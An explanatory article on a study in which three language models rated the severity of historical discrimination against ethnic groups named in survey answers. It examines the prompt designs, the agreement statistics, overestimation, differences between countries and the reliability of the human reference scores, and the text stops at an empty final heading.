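# Why language models misjudge the severity of historical discrimination, and why they do so unevenly across countries

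## How a language model is asked to score historical discrimination

Researchers in public health and sociology have begun to ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate how severely a country has discriminated against an ethnic group over its history. In a typical case, a person living in Algeria answers an online survey question about ethnic background with one French word, "algérien". The model receives that word, the name of the country and a description of a five-level scale, and must return a whole number from 1 (little or no discrimination) to 5 (the most severe discrimination).

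The number is a severity score, and the word the respondent typed is an identity label. To produce the score, the model has to identify which people the label refers to, recall what it has learned about their past in Algeria, and place that past on the scale. It can go wrong at each step. For example, someone who takes "algérien" to mean the country's majority population, which runs the state, will find little discrimination, while someone who thinks first of French colonial rule, which lasted until 1962, may find a great deal.

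*Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models* (Chatterjee, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compared model scores with human ones for ten countries. It found that large errors were mostly too high and that agreement was much weaker for some countries than for others. The paper calls what it measures "oppression", meaning a social hierarchy that keeps some groups at a lower status, shuts them out of institutions and dehumanises them. This is much broader than unfair treatment by an employer or a landlord. The scale the models had to apply also uses the word "oppression".

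### Why researchers want such a number

Suppose a health researcher wants to compare many countries to see whether people from historically mistreated groups fared worse in the pandemic. The researcher can't rely on census categories, because they are not comparable across countries. Of the 103 census questionnaires reviewed in the United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025), 57 had a question on ethnicity. The share ranged from 11 of 13 in Oceania to 10 of 27 in Asia. France and Germany collect no ethnicity data, according to *Comparing ethnicity data for different countries* (2022), a post on the British government blog Data in government, and French law forbids collecting it outside special circumstances.

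Countries that do ask sort people differently. The same post gives the example of Iranians, whom the US census counted as white, while in the 2011 census of England and Wales people who gave their ethnicity as Iranian were more often in the Asian or "other" group. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, which governs US federal data on race and ethnicity, has since added a separate category for Middle Eastern or North African people. The census may not adopt it, since the bureau has dropped its plan for better questions, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

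Longer lists of tick-boxes would be only a partial solution, because no single question can include every group people ask for. A British consultation on the standard ethnicity question, which ran on the Office for National Statistics website from October 2025 to February 2026, received requests for more than 180 additional groups.

Governments also publish deprivation indices, but these do not measure historical discrimination. The *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) cover 33,755 small areas of England and combine seven separate indices to give each area an overall position. Income and employment together make up 45 per cent of the total, and the rest includes housing, health, schooling and crime. Such an index can show that a neighbourhood is poor, but it has no figure for how the country has treated Roma or Jewish people, and it would not reflect a prosperous minority's long history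 of persecution.

Free-text answers avoid the categories because people name themselves in their own words. But researchers must turn answers such as "Arabo-musulman", "Blanca" and "Cornish/Irish" into numbers before they can run a regression. Doing that by hand takes a person who knows the history of each country, and Chatterjee and colleagues regard this as logistically impossible for most projects that lack specialists from every country they cover. A language model is attractive because it handles many languages, has had some text about nearly every country in its training, and costs very little per answer, but it is only useful if its scores are good enough.

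### The survey answers and the five levels

The answers came from a multilingual survey on the non-medical effects of COVID-19 on people's lives. The survey team recruited respondents online, through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents answered the question "How would you describe your ethnic background?", which had versions in French, Spanish, Italian, Mandarin, Arabic, Hindi and American Sign Language. They also picked their country of residence from a list of more than 170. The score is based on residence rather than birthplace, so a person born in India who lives in Canada gets a score for the position of Indians in Canada.

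Chatterjee and colleagues drew 334 answers from this material: 50 each from Australia and Brazil, 49 each from the United States and Puerto Rico (which they treat as a country), 43 from Canada, 35 from Algeria, 21 from Sweden, 14 from Palestine, 12 from Madagascar and 11 from Finland. They chose these ten countries to cover different regions and to include both stable and conflict-affected places.

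Student researchers trained in sociological methods then gave every answer a reference score, which the study uses as the human standard for comparing the models. They consulted academic publications, historical accounts and policy documents, wrote down their reasons and sources, and agreed on each score through discussion. The reference scores are therefore considered judgements rather than known facts.

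Humans and models worked from the same five definitions, which in paraphrase are these:

1. *Little to no oppression.* The group is the most privileged in its society. It belonged to the dominant institutions and culture or merged into them easily, and its members run no extra health or social risk because of their ethnicity.
2. *Low.* The group is the second most privileged. It met few obstacles to assimilation and has had broad access to resources, with occasional bias or stereotyping.
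3. *Moderate.* The group sits in the middle. Assimilation was not easy, access to institutional power is incomplete, and bias recurs. Its members are often visible in some fields and scarce in others.
4. *High.* The group has lived through long-standing institutional exclusion, such as colonisation, forced assimilation, segregation or legal discrimination. It may have had a partial place in law and society, but a subordinate one, and the disadvantage often persists.
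5. *Severe.* The group is the most oppressed in its society. The dominant institutions shut it out, at least in the past, and its members remain the likeliest to meet violence, systemic barriers and severe health risks.

These definitions mix a group's rank within its own society ("most privileged", "most oppressed") with the absolute severity of its treatment. The two usually give the same score, but a country's worst-treated minority would score 5 by rank and 3 by severity if it had faced only moderate discrimination.

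In the Algerian case, the score also depends on the period being rated. Algeria's majority was colonised, which is one of the markers of level 4, but it now staffs the dominant institutions, which is the marker of level 1. The definitions do not specify which period takes precedence, so the rater has to decide.

### The prompt and its three versions

Chatterjee and colleagues built their prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, from five parts that always appear in the same order. The *system role* casts the model as "a knowledgeable cultural sociologist". The *identity statement* gives the respondent's country and identity label in the first person. The *instruction* is to choose the number on the scale that best fits the respondent's situation, explain the choice, and use no factors outside the scale's definitions. The *scale* lists those five definitions. The *output format*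 is a rating from 1 to 5, followed by a brief explanation.

The definitions describe groups, but the instruction refers to "my situation", as though one person were asking about their own life. A model that follows the instruction literally is therefore doing a slightly different task from the one the human raters did.

The plain version of the prompt, which the paper calls "vanilla", has only these five parts. The second version adds chain-of-thought prompting, a common technique in which the user asks a model to reason in steps before answering. The model had to work through three questions before choosing a level: whether the group has historically faced institutional oppression in the country, what its position was within government, education and the legal system, and whether it suffered long-term structural disadvantage compared with dominant groups. All three questions presuppose that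 the model already knows which group the label means.

The third version is rule-guided prompting, which adds explicit scoring rules. The researchers wrote the rules after preliminary trials in which models leaned too heavily on recent events, on stereotypes, and on the assumption that a group with a hard history in much of the world must have had one everywhere. There are six:

1. Only historical and systemic factors count. The model must leave aside a group's cultural contributions, its economic success and the achievements of individuals.
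2. The model must judge the group's history inside the named country. Asian, Jewish or Latino people have not met the same treatment in every society, and "Hispanic" can call for one score in the United States and another in Brazil.
3. A national label such as "Canadian" or "Brazilian" refers to the country's dominant ethnic group, unless a further word marks a minority.
4. Where a person names both privileged and historically oppressed ancestors, the score should lean towards the oppressed side, especially if the society has assigned people to groups on that basis. The paper's example is the "one-drop rule", an American doctrine, written into state statutes, under which any trace of African ancestry made a person Black.
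5. Without evidence of structural disadvantage, the score should be low. General trends, recent events and stereotypes are not evidence.
6. A score of 4 or 5 requires long-term, institutionalised exclusion in several major areas of life, such as housing, education and voting, with few efforts at inclusion. A group that has faced discrimination but kept meaningful access to schooling, jobs and civic life is a candidate for 3.

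The rule on national labels nearly determines the score for the Algerian case. "Algérien" is a national label with no qualifier, so it refers to the dominant group, which belongs at or near level 1. Under the other two versions of the prompt, the model has to infer without the rule that the label refers to the dominant group.

The rules on missing evidence and on the threshold for a 4 can only lower scores, while the rule on mixed ancestry raises them. The rules are therefore scoring conventions as much as reminders to think about history. If a model agrees more with the human raters once it has the rules, it may have learned which conventions those raters prefer without learning anything more about Algeria.

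### The models and where their answers come from

Chatterjee and colleagues ran all three versions of the prompt on Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, a small, fast relative of GPT-4. With 334 answers, three prompts and three models, this produced 3,006 scores. They sent each request separately so that one respondent's score could not affect the next. To make the output as repeatable as possible, they set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning that they contained no examples of correctly scored answers.

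GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, and both companies have since released several generations of much stronger systems. The 2025 error rates therefore don't indicate how often a current model would make mistakes. The study's design remains more relevant, because any model doing this task still has to interpret a label, recall a history and apply a threshold.

A model acquires what it brings to the task in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. A company feeds the model a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the text's actual continuation more probable. What the model can later produce about Algeria depends on the sentences it had to predict, not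 on facts entered by hand. A claim that recurs on thousands of pages generally affects the model far more than one that appears in a single monograph.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, the company trains the model further on good answers that people have written and on comparisons in which people or other models have picked the better of two answers. This makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely, and it is how a model learns to reply to a request for a rating with a rating. The company also uses post-training to shape how the model handles sensitive subjects, including racism and colonial violence.

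Both stages matter more than usual in this study because the models could not look up documents, so everything they added to the wording of the prompt came from their training. Chatterjee and colleagues mention retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant texts before it answers, as an alternative design that could change the outcome.

### Five ways to measure agreement

The study reports five measures of how well model scores match reference scores. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, as an invented example with five cases shows. Model A scores every case one level above the reference. Model B matches the reference on three cases but scores one far too high and one far too low.

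| Case | Reference score | Model A | Signed error, A | Model B | Signed error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 2 | −2 |

The *signed error* is the model's score minus the reference score, so it is positive when the model overestimates and negative when it underestimates. It is the only quantity here that shows the direction of a mistake, though it is not one of the five measures. Its average is +1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, whose two mistakes cancel out.

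*Mean absolute error* drops the signs before averaging, so that nothing can cancel:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

where $m_i$ is the model's score for case $i$, $h_i$ the human one and $n$ the number of cases. Model A has an error of 1.0 and Model B one of 0.8. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the two scores are identical: none for Model A, 60 per cent for Model B.

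*Cohen's kappa* corrects accuracy for luck. Two raters who both hand out a lot of 1s will sometimes agree even if neither has looked at the case. With $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share to expect by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the sum, over all levels, of the share of cases that the human raters put at that level times the share that the model put there. For Model B, the products are 0.4 × 0.2 for level 1 and 0.2 × 0.4 for each of levels 2 and 3. They add up to 0.24, which gives a kappa of 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Model A has a kappa of −0.19, worse than chance, because it never assigns the right level. This basic form of kappa treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four.

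*Correlation* concerns something else, namely whether the model's scores rise and fall together with the human ones. The study uses two kinds. Pearson's is

$$r = \frac{\sum (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ are the two averages. Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it registers only the order of the cases. Both run from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts each rater's own average first, a constant amount added to every score disappears from it. Model A, wrong in every single case, has a perfect correlation of 1 on both measures. Model B, right in three cases out of five, has a Pearson correlation of 0.18 and a Spearman correlation of 0.14.

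Model A's scores have a level shift, which means that most are higher (or most are lower) than those of human raters. Once the shift is known, subtracting one from each score corrects it. Subtraction can't correct Model B's scores because they put the cases in the wrong order. Overestimation and weak correlation are therefore separate faults, and neither is evidence of the other.

This distinction matters when comparing countries. If a model matched the human scores except that it added one level to every Algerian answer, its correlation within Algeria would still be perfect. A low correlation there has to come from how the model orders Algerian respondents, or from the scale stopping at 5, which leaves less room to separate groups already near the top. The correlation also depends on how much the reference scores vary. Where human raters gave nearly everyone in a country the same score,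 a model's mistake on one or two answers can lower the correlation sharply. Where they gave everyone the same score, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

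## What the models got wrong, and how firm the figures are

Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved the best result in the study when its prompt included the six scoring rules, matching the human raters' score on 203 of the 334 survey answers. Its scores were off by 0.401 of a level on average and had a correlation of 0.852 with the reference scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst under chain-of-thought prompting, matching the human score on only 118 answers.

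Chatterjee and colleagues report five measures for each of the nine combinations of model and prompt. In the table, the number of exact matches is the accuracy multiplied by 334.

| Model | Prompt | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Exact matches | Kappa | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Plain | 0.509 | 0.515 | 172 | 0.374 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chain-of-thought | 0.560 | 0.512 | 171 | 0.374 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
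| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rules | 0.401 | 0.608 | 203 | 0.482 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 0.614 | 0.419 | 140 | 0.239 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chain-of-thought | 0.749 | 0.353 | 118 | 0.190 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rules | 0.521 | 0.542 | 181 | 0.408 | 0.755 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 0.461 | 0.581 | 194 | 0.448 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chain-of-thought | 0.497 | 0.536 | 179 | 0.398 | 0.819 | 0.836 |
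| GPT-4o mini | Rules | 0.446 | 0.575 | 192 | 0.440 | 0.820 | 0.831 |

Gemini's best run got 131 answers wrong. These errors total 134 levels (0.401 × 334), so at most three answers were off by more than one level. A researcher could probably use these scores to separate groups with severe histories of discrimination from groups with almost none. The scores are much less useful for telling a 2 from a 3, because about two in five are wrong, nearly all by one level.

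Some of the exact matches are luck. Gemini and the human raters would have agreed on about 24 per cent of the answers by chance, given how often each of them used each level. This figure is calculated from Gemini's accuracy of 0.608 and kappa of 0.482.

The order of the models is also less certain than it looks in the table. Gemini's accuracy of 0.608 on 334 answers has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.66. (Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated samples, on average.) GPT-4o mini's accuracy with the rules, 0.575, lies inside that range. Because both models scored the same answers, a paired comparison is fairer. It uses only the answers that one model got right and the other got wrong. Gemini's lead of 11 answers would be statistically significant on the usual paired test only if there were no more than 31 such answers. Each model got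 more than 130 wrong, so there may well have been more than 31.

### How much the rules helped

Gemini produced 31 more exact matches with the rules than with the plain prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 41 more. GPT-4o mini produced two fewer, which lowered its accuracy from 0.581 to 0.575. That drop is too small to count as harm, but the rules did not improve this model's accuracy.

Chatterjee and colleagues write that the rules consistently reduced error and improved agreement across all models. Every model had its lowest mean absolute error and highest Pearson correlation with the rules, although GPT-4o mini's Pearson correlation rose only from 0.819 under chain-of-thought to 0.820. But GPT-4o mini had its best accuracy and kappa with the plain prompt, and its best Spearman correlation under chain-of-thought.

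Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy for all three models, by one answer for Gemini, 15 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet GPT-4o mini's two correlations rose. Reasoning in steps apparently helped this model put the groups in the right order while making it worse at choosing the exact level.

The opposite happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo received the rules. It had more exact matches than Gemini had with the plain prompt (181 against 172), even though Gemini's scores tracked the order of the cases much better (Pearson correlation of 0.831 against 0.755). One would expect this if the rules mainly taught the model the human raters' scoring conventions.

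The reported gains may be too large. The researchers based the rules on preliminary trials, and the paper mentions no separate set of answers kept back for the final test. If the trials used some of the same 334 answers, the rules may fit those answers better than they would fit new ones.

### Which way the large errors went

Chatterjee and colleagues count errors by direction only where a model missed by at least two levels. Under chain-of-thought prompting, 49 of these scores were too high (38 by two levels and 11 by three) and 8 were too low (7 by two levels and 1 by three). With the rules, 17 were too high (10 by two levels and 7 by three) and 7 were too low, all by two levels.

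The paper does not spell out which runs these counts cover, but its results table makes it possible to check. Every wrong score is off by at least one level. If all of a model's wrong scores were off by exactly one, its mean absolute error would equal its share of wrong scores. Anything above that must come from larger misses, and multiplying by 334 turns it into a number of levels:

$$\text{surplus levels} = (\text{MAE} - \text{share wrong}) \times 334$$

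A two-level error adds one surplus level and a three-level error adds two. Under chain-of-thought, Gemini has (0.560 − 0.488) × 334, or 24, surplus levels, GPT-3.5 Turbo has 34 and GPT-4o mini has 11, for a total of 69. The published counts for that prompt include 45 two-level and 12 three-level errors, which also give 69 (45 + 2 × 12). With the rules, the three models have 3, 21 and 7 surplus levels, a total of 31. The counts include 17 two-level and 7 three-level errors, which also give 31 (17 + 2 × 7).

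The counts therefore pool all three models, so each prompt has 1,002 scores behind it, and they leave out no large error. They do leave out every error of one level, and those are the great majority:

| Prompt | Wrong scores, of 1,002 | Two or more levels too high | Two or more levels too low | One level off, direction not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 534 | 49 | 8 | 477 |
| Rules | 426 | 17 | 7 | 402 |

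The text gives the direction of the error, too high or too low, for 57 of the 534 wrong scores under chain-of-thought (about one in nine) and 24 of the 426 with the rules (about one in eighteen). Chatterjee and colleagues state that all three models overestimated more than they underestimated, but they give no number for the one-level errors.

Those errors matter for deciding whether the models had an upward level shift. With the rules, the large errors add up to 41 levels too high and 14 too low, and the difference of 27 levels raises the average of the 1,002 scores by less than 0.03 of a level. The average signed error therefore depends mostly on the direction of the 402 one-level errors. It would be +0.43 if all of them were too high, −0.37 if all were too low, and almost exactly zero if 215 were too low and 187 too high. Under chain-of-thought, the large errors raise the average by 0.09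 of a level, and 285 of the 477 one-level errors would have to be too low to cancel that.

The published counts show that most of the large errors were overestimates, but not that the models' scores were too high overall. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score to correct for overestimation could therefore make them less accurate.

#### Differences between the models

The upward errors also vary by model. Over the three prompts together, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 14 scores that were three levels too high and 33 that were two levels too high. Gemini gave two that were three levels too high and 22 that were two too high. For GPT-4o mini, the text gives only the underestimates, 13 of which were two levels too low, more than for either of the other models. The surplus calculation limits how many large overestimates GPT-4o mini could have made. Its three runs have 32 surplus levels in total, and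 the 13 underestimates account for 13 of them, which leaves at most 19 large overestimates, or fewer if some were three levels too high. Its large errors were therefore much more evenly split between too high and too low than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so GPT-4o mini is weak evidence that language models generally overestimate.

There are no published counts by direction for the plain prompt, but the results table gives it 33 surplus levels, close to the 31 with the rules. The rules therefore reduced large errors sharply compared with chain-of-thought, but barely at all compared with the plain prompt. Between the plain prompt and the rules, surplus levels fell from eight to three for Gemini and from 14 to seven for GPT-4o mini, but rose from 11 to 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three models, got many more answers exactly right with the rules, but its errors were more often large.

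The 1,002 scores for each prompt come from three models scoring the same 334 answers, so one confusing answer can count up to three times in any of these totals. Several respondents in a country may also have written the same label. Because of this overlap, the 49 large overestimates under chain-of-thought are not independent mistakes about history.

### The ends of the scale

Because the scale runs from 1 to 5, a model can only err by scoring too high when the human raters gave a group a 1 (a floor effect), and only by scoring too low when they gave it a 5 (a ceiling effect).

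The limits are tighter still for errors of two levels or more. Because the scale runs from 1 to 5, a model can't rate a level 2 group two levels too low or a level 4 group two levels too high. Only a level 3 group can be rated two levels off in either direction. Whether large errors are too high or too low therefore depends heavily on how many answers in the sample have low reference scores.

A program that picks one of the five levels at random has no leaning towards high scores, but it will make more large overestimates than large underestimates if most of the reference scores are low. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 30 have a reference score of 1, 25 a 2, 20 a 3, 15 a 4 and 10 a 5. The program will miss by two levels or more on about 48 of them, with about 32 too high and 16 too low. If 50 of the answers were at level 1, 20 at level 2 and 10 at each of the others, it would produce about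 40 large overestimates and 12 large underestimates.

These two mixes are invented, and the paper's text does not give the real one, but they are still useful for comparison. With the rules, the ratio of large overestimates to large underestimates was about 2.4 to 1. This is between the random program's ratios of 2 to 1 and 3.3 to 1, so a floor effect alone could explain it. Under chain-of-thought, the ratio was about 6 to 1, which is harder to explain by a floor effect alone.

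Comparing the prompts gives better evidence, because the scale has the same floor for both. The models scored the same 334 answers against the same reference scores. Large overestimates rose from 17 with the rules to 49 under chain-of-thought, while large underestimates hardly changed, from 7 to 8. The limits of the scale cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the prompts, perhaps because the chain-of-thought questions direct a model's attention to past disadvantage.

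### The country gaps and their margins of error

Chatterjee and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation for each of the ten countries. They give no confidence intervals, although four of the correlations are based on 21 or fewer answers. The last column of the table gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the correlations and sample sizes using a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

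| Country | Answers | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 50 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Canada | 43 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| United States | 49 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| Australia | 50 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| Puerto Rico | 49 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Finland | 11 | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Palestine | 14 | 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.91 |
| Sweden | 21 | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
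| Algeria | 35 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.73 |
| Madagascar | 12 | 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 |

A correlation cannot go above 1, so when it is high, the uncertainty below it is larger than the uncertainty above it. Fisher's method deals with this by first stretching the correlation onto a scale without limits:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On that scale, the standard error (how much the figure would vary from sample to sample) is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of answers. For Brazil, $z$ is 1.293 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{47}$, or 0.146. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ is 1.007 to 1.579, which converts back to correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

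Madagascar's interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.83, nearly as high as the figure for Canada. Twelve answers are too few to show whether the models were good or useless at ordering Malagasy groups. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute Madagascar's low correlation to the small sample. They add that most scores there differed from the human ones by a single level, without major divergences.

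The evidence is stronger for Algeria. Its interval ends below where Brazil's begins, and on Fisher's scale the two countries are 3.1 standard errors apart, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 600 comparisons. Algeria is 2.5 standard errors from the United States but only 0.8 from Sweden, which is too small a gap to conclude that the models did worse on Algeria than on Sweden.

However, picking out Brazil and Algeria after seeing the results makes the gap between them look firmer than it is. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and the most distant pair would be some way apart even by chance. A joint test of whether all ten correlations could be noisy versions of one underlying value gives a statistic of 15.7, a little short of the conventional threshold of 16.9. On these figures alone, differences between countries are likely but not proved.

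The intervals are rough and probably too narrow. Fisher's method assumes that the answers are independent and that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, but respondents in the study may repeat one another's labels, and the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5. The paper also doesn't include an explanation of how nine runs became one correlation per country. Each figure could be a single correlation across all the runs, the average of nine separate correlations, or the result from only one combination of model and prompt. The choice matters because a country gap that comes mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo would matter little to someone using a better model.

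Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the models do better in Western countries with dominant global narratives. The country ranking fits this only loosely, since Brazil ranks first and Sweden ranks below both Palestine and Puerto Rico. The intervals for Sweden, Finland and Palestine are so wide that their order could easily change with another sample.

### When the reference scores hardly vary

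A low correlation can also arise without any extra mistakes by the model, if the human raters gave nearly every group in a country the same score. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Entrance examinations raise the same problem. A university may want to know how well its examination predicts later grades, but it has grades only for the applicants it admitted, who all scored high. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which select students by examination alone. The examination will look like a poorer predictor among those students than it would among all applicants.

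The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a model's score rises in a straight line with the reference score, apart from random errors that are equally large everywhere. Let $r$ be the correlation in a country with a wide spread of reference scores, and let $u$ be the spread in another country as a fraction of that, with both measured as standard deviations. The correlation in the second country is then

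$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Brazil's correlation is 0.86. If another country's reference scores vary 40 per cent as much as Brazil's, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.86, or 0.344, and the bottom is the square root of 0.260 + 0.118, or 0.615. That country's correlation is then 0.56, which is 0.30 lower than Brazil's, even though the model's errors are the same size in both.

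In a small sample, one or two answers can do the same. For example, a country might have 12 answers, ten with a reference score of 2 and two with a reference score of 3. A model that matches all of them has a correlation of 1. If it gives one of the 3s a 2 and one of the 2s a 3, it still matches ten of the 12 and is never more than one level off, but its correlation drops to 0.40. Madagascar's correlation of 0.50 could have arisen in a similar way, since it is based on 12 answers and most of the differences are one level.

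Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compares a new sensor with a reference instrument in healthy young adults. After exercise, the reference readings of blood oxygen were all between 96 and 99 per cent. Changing one of the new sensor's 20 readings by a few percentage points noticeably changed the correlation, and the paper attributes the low correlation to how alike the volunteers were.

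#### A case with a newer model

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) takes up the theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty depends on a balance between a strong state and a strong society. Songhori had four models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, on scales from 0 to 10, over ten-year periods. For each period, a model first listed the main events and trends and then gave its scores, with its scores for all earlier periods available.

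Songhori compared the scores Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave for the power of society with a civil-society index from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that combines the judgements of many country experts. The Spearman correlation was 0.89 for China, 0.87 for France and 0.70 for the United Kingdom. It was −0.10 for the United States, over 24 periods from 1789 to 2020.

Songhori attributes the low correlation for the United States to the V-Dem index, which rates American civil society high and nearly constant for the whole period, leaving almost no variation for a rank correlation to measure. This is more plausible than the model knowing less about American history than about Chinese history. Two other results fit the explanation. The same model's scores for state power in the same American periods had a correlation of 0.84 with a different V-Dem measure. And when Songhori compared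 changes from one period to the next instead of levels, the civil-society correlation was 0.26 for the United States, 0.21 for the United Kingdom and 0.40 for France, so the United States no longer stood out.

The flat index may not be the whole explanation, because the four models also agreed less about changes in American society than about changes in Chilean society. Songhori measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and found 0.47 for the United States and 0.83 for Chile. Part of the problem could therefore lie in how the models interpret American history. Still, the United States ranked third of ten countries in one study and came out below zero in another that used a much newer model, and the most obvious difference between the studies is how much the human scores changed.

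The results of Chatterjee and colleagues are easier to interpret than Songhori's in one respect. V-Dem's figures are almost certainly in the training data of the models Songhori tested, so a high correlation could come partly from memory. Chatterjee's team made its own reference scores and released them in 2025, after companies had built the three models it tested, so those models could not have memorised the scores, though models trained since then might have.

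Songhori also tested whether the language of the prompt could create differences between countries. The four models scored France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon again with prompts in French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish and Arabic. The average path of the scores moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the ten-point scales. This is some reassurance about studies that use an English template for every country, as Chatterjee and colleagues did. But the models often reasoned in English even when the prompt was in another language, so they may still have drawn on the same English sources.

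#### Whether a narrow spread could explain Algeria

Range restriction, a narrower spread of reference scores, may explain Madagascar's lower correlation but is unlikely to explain Algeria's. To lower the correlation from Brazil's 0.86 to Algeria's 0.52 by itself, it would require the standard deviation of Algerian reference scores to be about 36 per cent of Brazil's. But among the models' worst mistakes, Chatterjee and colleagues list at least three Algerian answers with a reference score of 1 and at least three with a reference score of 4. Even if the other 29 answers all had the same score, Algeria's standard deviation would be about 0.65 of a level, so Brazil's would have to be about 1.8. The highest possible value on this scale is 2, which would require half of the answers to be at level 1 and half at level 5.

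The listed mistakes also go in both directions, which lowers a correlation most. Models repeatedly gave a 4 to Algerian labels that the human raters had given a 1, and gave a 1 or a 2 to some that the raters had given a 4.

It is unclear which models this applies to. Chatterjee and colleagues report that most of the largest divergences came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain-of-thought prompting or Algeria, but their paper doesn't break down the Algerian correlation by run. The surplus levels provide a partial answer. Scoring a group at 4 when its reference score is 1 adds two surplus levels, and Gemini with the rules had only three in all 334 answers, so in that run it made this mistake at most once across all countries, including Algeria.

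## The human scores that models are compared with

A model that rates "algérien" a 4 is counted as overestimating by three levels only because the human raters gave that label a 1. If that 1 depends on a debatable reading of the scale, part of the models' error on Algeria is a disagreement about what the score should measure.

### How the raters worked

The raters were students with backgrounds in public health, political science and anthropology. Chatterjee and colleagues also call them human experts and their scores the ground truth. When discussing the study's limitations, though, they accept that expert judgement depends on context and may reflect scholarly disputes, or gaps in the data on some regions and languages.

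The team settled each score through discussion and did not calculate intercoder agreement, which is how often raters choose the same score when they work separately. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how well the models did. Gemini's 61 per cent with the rules would be close to human performance if two students working alone would have matched on 65 per cent of the answers, but far below it if they would have matched on 95 per cent.

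The published correlations do set a lower limit on the quality of the reference scores. Statisticians use "reliability" for the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between cases rather than raters' errors. Provided that a model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, its correlation with the reference scores can't exceed the square root of their reliability:

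$$r \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Ignoring sampling error, Gemini's best correlation, 0.852, therefore implies that the human scores have a reliability of at least 0.73 across the ten countries. For Algeria, the correlation is 0.52, so the lower bound is only 0.27. The Algerian result could come from poor model scores, inconsistent human scores or both.

Discussion among the students probably removed some careless mistakes, but it also removed the evidence of doubt. In the final scores, a 1 that every student chose immediately looks the same as a 1 they settled on after a long argument over whether to give a 1 or a 4.

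### Six Algerian labels

Chatterjee and colleagues list six Algerian labels among those on which humans and models disagree most. The human raters gave a 1 to "Arabo-musulman" (Arab-Muslim), "magrebin" (a misspelling of the French word for a person from the Maghreb, or north-west Africa) and "algérien". They gave a 4 to "North African", its French equivalent "Nord-africaine", and "Musulemane" (a misspelling of the French word for a Muslim woman).

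These scores are hard to reconcile. "Maghrébin" and "Nord-africain" are near-synonyms in everyday French, yet the raters scored them three levels apart. An Arab-Muslim is by definition a Muslim, but "Arabo-musulman" received the lowest score on the scale and "Musulemane" the second highest. The paper gives no reason for either difference. The raters may have taken "North African" to mean the region's indigenous Berbers, but "magrebin" could equally mean them. The scoring rule on national labels does not explain the differences either, since only "algérien" is a national label.

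### What French rule did to the majority

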